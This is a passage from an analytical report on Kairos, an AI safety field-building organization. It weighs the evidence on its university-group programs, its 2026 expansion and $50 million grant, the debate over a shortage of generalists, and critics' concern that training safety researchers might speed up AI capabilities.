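João was in a good position to know whether the group would have started without a mentor, since founders usually remember what nearly stopped them. A mentor who gets someone past that point can reasonably claim much of the credit. The factor of five is much less useful, because it could refer to the number of members, their careers or how well the events went, and João couldn't observe how the group would have done without a mentor.

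The other organizers make more modest claims. James, at Oxford, found that time spent on FSP was "always a better use of time than the counterfactual". This compares the calls and workshops favorably with other uses of James's time, but it doesn't imply that the Oxford group would have been much worse without them. Carola, at Turin, mentions good advice and also ideas for a personal career in AI safety. Jasmine, at Cornell, mostly praises a mentor for being experienced, helpful and flexible.

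Kairos chose these quotations for a page inviting people to apply, so they can't show what the typical organizer thought, but they make it plausible that the benefit varies a lot. An organizer with no experienced colleagues nearby has more to gain from a weekly call than one at a university where several people already know how to run a group. An average over all fellows could hide this difference. It would be useful to know how many of the 51 universities had a group before their fellows applied.

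### The 2023 survey of career influences

The best-known evidence for university groups in general is the 2023 Open Philanthropy survey that Chin and Rodskog cite. Open Philanthropy conducted it partly to evaluate its own grants. Respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff at research, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path, without giving them a list to choose from.

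Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, followed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, with 66, and the EA Global conferences, with 38. Respondents had to come up with the answers themselves, which makes the result more reliable, since a list of programs might have reminded them of a club they had barely attended. But "university group" combines many clubs, including EA groups, while 80,000 Hours is a single organization, so the ranking doesn't mean that any particular group had more influence than 80,000 Hours.

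The sample was also far from random. Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, whose staff may be more likely than others to have come through a student group. Respondents also knew that the survey came from a major funder of such groups, which could have brought the groups to mind. Open Philanthropy recognized both problems and tried to correct for them in its own use of the data.

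Even if the true share were half as large, one in eight people naming a student club among their top four influences would be impressive for something this cheap. This is a good reason to think that university groups can matter, but it is much weaker evidence about Kairos, which only has an effect of its own if it makes groups better or starts ones that wouldn't otherwise exist. The answers mostly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. Kairos started in 2024, so none of the 82 could have been in a group that it had supported.

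## Why did Kairos change its strategy in 2026, and what do critics say?

Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and wants 18 by the end of the year. It decided to expand partly because more money was available, and partly because it had come to believe that AI safety needed people to run things more than it needed researchers. It has since concluded that its most promising participants start contributing much sooner than it had expected, so it is investing more in university groups. Critics worry that Kairos is trying to do too much at once, and that some of the people it trains will help AI companies move faster.

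### The change in February 2026

Until January, Kairos had favored programs that could add participants at little extra cost. Pathfinder is one example, because other organizers do the mentoring for a few hundred dollars a semester. SPAR also relies on outside mentors, and it has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over. But the three people running these two large programs had little time for anything else.

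In February, Kairos decided to hire many more people and start more projects. It cited its new view of what the field lacked, the extra funding, and greater confidence that it could carry out ambitious plans. It took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops for students considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. With Constellation, it also created the Generator Residency, a three-month program for generalists, who run programs, operations or organizations rather than do research.

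### The shortage of generalists

Topaz, Covarrubias and two co-authors argued for this in April in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists.* They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programs for other work, such as journalism, communications and founding organizations, to train around 300. They estimated that Pathfinder and the few field-building places on another fellowship, Astra, together led to only 5 to 10 field-building hires a year.

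Pathfinder is one of the seven programs, and with around 100 organizers a semester, it could make up a third or more of the 300. But Kairos acknowledged that the "vast majority" of Pathfinder fellows still intended to become researchers, so the number of people preparing for other work is probably much smaller. Kairos also runs SPAR, which takes more than 400 people a round. At two rounds a year, that would be at least a third of all the research fellows, though some of them presumably do a second fellowship within the year and are counted twice.

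These totals don't show a shortage by themselves. The same post estimates that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do generalist work. If the ratio is roughly ten to one, training seven or eight researchers for each fellow trained for other work isn't obviously too many. Hiring provides stronger evidence. After talking to about 30 senior leaders in six months, Kairos reported that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five people who meet the core requirements. Kairos did not name the organizations because it had not asked their permission to discuss recent hiring rounds.

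*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the available evidence, also lists operations roles among the hardest to fill. The review is only partly independent, since Topaz gave feedback on it and it gives the same estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. Much of what it reports about generalists relies on anecdotes and unpublished interviews. It also reports that senior people are especially scarce. Employers want experienced people who care about the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. Kairos mainly trains people early in their careers, so it can supply more juniors now but will need years to produce a head of operations.

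The argument matters for student groups because running one is already the usual way into field-building. Would-be researchers can move through a series of courses and fellowships, each of which helps with the next application, while would-be generalists typically run a strong group and then hope that a field-building organization will hire them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says most organizers still choose research because they usually study computer science or a related field and because technical jobs tend to pay better. It credits Kairos with getting more organizers to consider field-building, but gives no figures.

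### Can an experienced manager learn the field in three weeks?

A commenter on the April post, who does this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of issues, thought Kairos was asking for too much knowledge of AI safety. The commenter argued that a really good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, while management skills are much harder to teach.

One of the co-authors, apparently Covarrubias, replied that a program manager at a small organization makes strategic decisions every week, and tends to get them wrong without understanding the field well. In the co-author's experience, newcomers start with very mistaken ideas about the field's priorities. They can take months to learn enough, and often never do. Larger organizations such as Coefficient Giving can divide the work more narrowly, so many of their roles need less background.

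Another commenter was not convinced, and pointed out that someone can manage a training course's budget, staff and timetable while a specialist writes the content. Small organizations could also share experienced managers part-time. An applicant with more than 12 years of experience building organizations said they were repeatedly rejected at the CV stage because they had no background in AI safety.

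Both sides are mostly generalizing from their own experience, and they may have different jobs in mind. Someone choosing which students to fund needs to know more about AI safety than someone booking the venue for their workshop. But the disagreement affects how much Kairos should expect from student groups. Former organizers have a big advantage if the background takes months to learn, because they already have it. If three weeks is enough, hiring experienced managers from elsewhere would fill many of these jobs faster.

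The Generator Residency offered 15 to 30 places from June to August 2026, and about 1,500 people applied. Residents worked at Constellation's offices, where they pitched a project and carried it out with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. Kairos hoped that most residents looking for jobs would find full-time work within 12 months of the program, and it is too early to tell whether they will. But some projects have already continued past the summer. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two programs that came out of the residency: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy.

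### Why Kairos became more optimistic about students

When Kairos started, it estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years to have an impact. It considered a major change of direction because much of the investment in them would produce results too late if AI became transformative within a few years. Kairos now estimates that they need around 5 to 9 months, which is the main reason it gives for investing more in university groups.

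The estimate covers only a minority of participants, whom Kairos describes as perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, which would be about 30 organizers a semester. Kairos focuses on them because it thinks a few people account for most of a program's value. But it admits that it is hard to say exactly who belongs to this group, and it has not published the data or defined what counts as impact.

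Kairos has noticed many people changing direction unusually fast. Some have dropped out of university to work on AI safety, and others have left well-paid jobs to study it intensively. More people have also become involved in politics, for example by canvassing for candidates who care about the issue. These are signs of urgency, but someone who quits a job to study may still be a year away from useful work.

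Recent data can also make the time look shorter than it is, because they capture the job that someone who joined in fall 2025 found six months later, but not the job that someone else will need two years to find. If Kairos considers people promising partly because they move quickly, its top group will be quick. The change is probably real to some extent, because Kairos has seen more people make risky career moves than it did two years ago. But 5 to 9 months is better read as an impression of the fastest participants than as a measured average.

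Even if undergraduates took a year to start a job, the old objection to supporting them would be weaker. But groups already struggle to find new leaders, and they would need one sooner if an organizer dropped out to take a job instead of staying until graduation.

Interest in the field has also grown. SPAR received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants cited recent developments such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Kairos thinks a larger share of the applications are weak, but that there are also more strong ones.

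### $50 million, including $9.5 million for groups

In September 2026, Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Because the funder helped design the strategy it was paying for, the size of the grant is not much of an independent endorsement.

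Kairos has $9.5 million for university groups over the same period. If this is part of the $50 million, groups get 19% of the total. Divided among nearly 100 groups, it would be about $48,000 per group per year, more than the top of the range that Open Philanthropy used to pay for group expenses. Kairos probably doesn't intend to give every group that much for ordinary expenses. Some of the money will presumably go to new groups and to the more expensive kinds of support it is now considering.

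The main change is a dedicated team for university groups, which went in a year from taking up a fraction of Kairos' time to being one of its core priorities. Kairos is considering hiring full-time regional organizers who would each serve several groups. They could be particularly useful when a group's leadership changes, because they would still be there after its founders graduated. Kairos is also considering residencies where top organizers could learn from other groups and help them. It wants to start groups at strong universities, fund more student-run events and give the strongest groups more hands-on help.

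Kairos advertised for a head of groups to choose among these plans. Applications were due September 25, and the job was to start in October or early November. Kairos also advertised for a generalist to work with organizers, start new groups and help the best organizers move into full-time jobs. As of early December, Kairos does not appear to have announced who got either job or how many people joined the fall 2026 round of Pathfinder. That round began in early August, so a new head would have arrived too late to change much before spring.

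### Starting groups at more universities

One of these plans, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, launched publicly in July to look for founders at strong universities. It had found no AI safety group at 63 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Chin and Rodskog, who lead the initiative, think many of these universities have capable potential founders, but that few ever start a group. A founder has to discover AI safety without a local group, learn that programs like Pathfinder exist, and be willing to take on the work.

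The AI Safety Seeding Initiative looks for such students on social media, in online communities and through referrals. After a short call, it helps promising candidates find co-founders, build a website, plan the group and apply to Pathfinder. It may also take over some of the organizing or send volunteers from other groups. It has published a list of 36 priority universities and colleges, including Duke, New York University and Howard. It focused first on the United States but expects to expand to other countries.

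The diagnosis is plausible, but some of these universities may have too few interested students. A founder who needs a stranger's encouragement and organizing help might also be less likely to keep a group going. The published list makes this easier to check than most of Kairos' work, because anyone can look up in a year or two how many of the 36 universities have an active group. Fall 2026 would be too early for a fair test, since the public call for referrals came only 12 days before Pathfinder's deadline.

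### Too many projects at once

Comments on Kairos' funding announcement included a warning about growing too quickly and advice to be ready to fire people afterwards rather than be stuck with an organization its leaders can't steer. They also included a concern that Kairos was spreading itself thin and overestimating how clearly it could define success in each new area. Nobody from Kairos appears to have replied.

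The worry about Kairos taking on too much is understandable. Besides running SPAR, supporting groups and running the Generator Residency, it is expanding its workshops to new audiences, including mid-career professionals. It is also building Talent Commons, a database through which organizations can share information about promising people with their consent. It plans to open an incubator for new organizations in early 2027 and to create a team for projects that respond to short-lived opportunities. Kairos had 12 people in September for these seven areas, and even 18 would average fewer than three per area.

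Kairos plans to give its main programs their own teams and set up a proper operations department. It also says it will change its bets when the assumptions behind them fail. That requires knowing when a program isn't working, which is difficult even for its older programs. However, the expansion will probably give student groups more attention than they got when three people ran everything.

### Could training safety researchers speed up AI?

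Another commenter asked how Kairos would make sure the people it trains don't end up helping AI companies move faster. Safety work might let a company build more powerful systems sooner. The commenter argued that more safety research could even make things worse if political action is the main thing missing.

A university group organizer who doesn't work for Kairos defended it, saying that it screens for people who care about AI going well and helps them think about questions such as whether to work at an AI company. It also supports policy work. The organizer argued that safety is much more neglected than capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, so Kairos's work would probably still be worthwhile even if it accidentally trained one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher. The organizer thought the actual ratio was much better.

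The commenter answered with an example in which the current speed of AI progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. It has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a program trains 100 more of each. The organizer's reasoning would make this a good trade, because the number of safety researchers doubles while the number of capabilities researchers grows by only 11%.

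But in the commenter's example, AI companies need safety researchers to make progress, and high salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities work. With 200 safety researchers, the companies could employ 1,800 capabilities researchers. They would have 1,000 after the training and could hire the other 800 themselves, so progress might go twice as fast. The result would be the same if the program had trained only safety researchers, so a better ratio among Kairos' participants, which was part of the organizer's defense, would make no difference.

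The fixed ratio is too strict to describe real companies, which could keep going with fewer safety researchers. Some safety research could also slow them down, for example by showing that a model is too dangerous to release. But the commenter has a point about safety research that makes models more reliable and easier to sell. The size of the problem depends on where participants work and what they do there. Kairos does not seem to have said how many of the roughly 80 people it found in AI safety jobs work at AI companies.

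The commenter felt that the organizer had not really engaged with the concern, and suggested that a good answer would be a robust program encouraging people to leave their jobs if they think they are making the situation worse. Advice about whether to join an AI company is useful, but people get it before they have a salary and colleagues there. The commenter thought Kairos' other fellowships were "more straightforwardly good", but didn't know how much of the $50 million those fellowships would receive. Apart from the $9.5 million for groups, Kairos has not published a breakdown.
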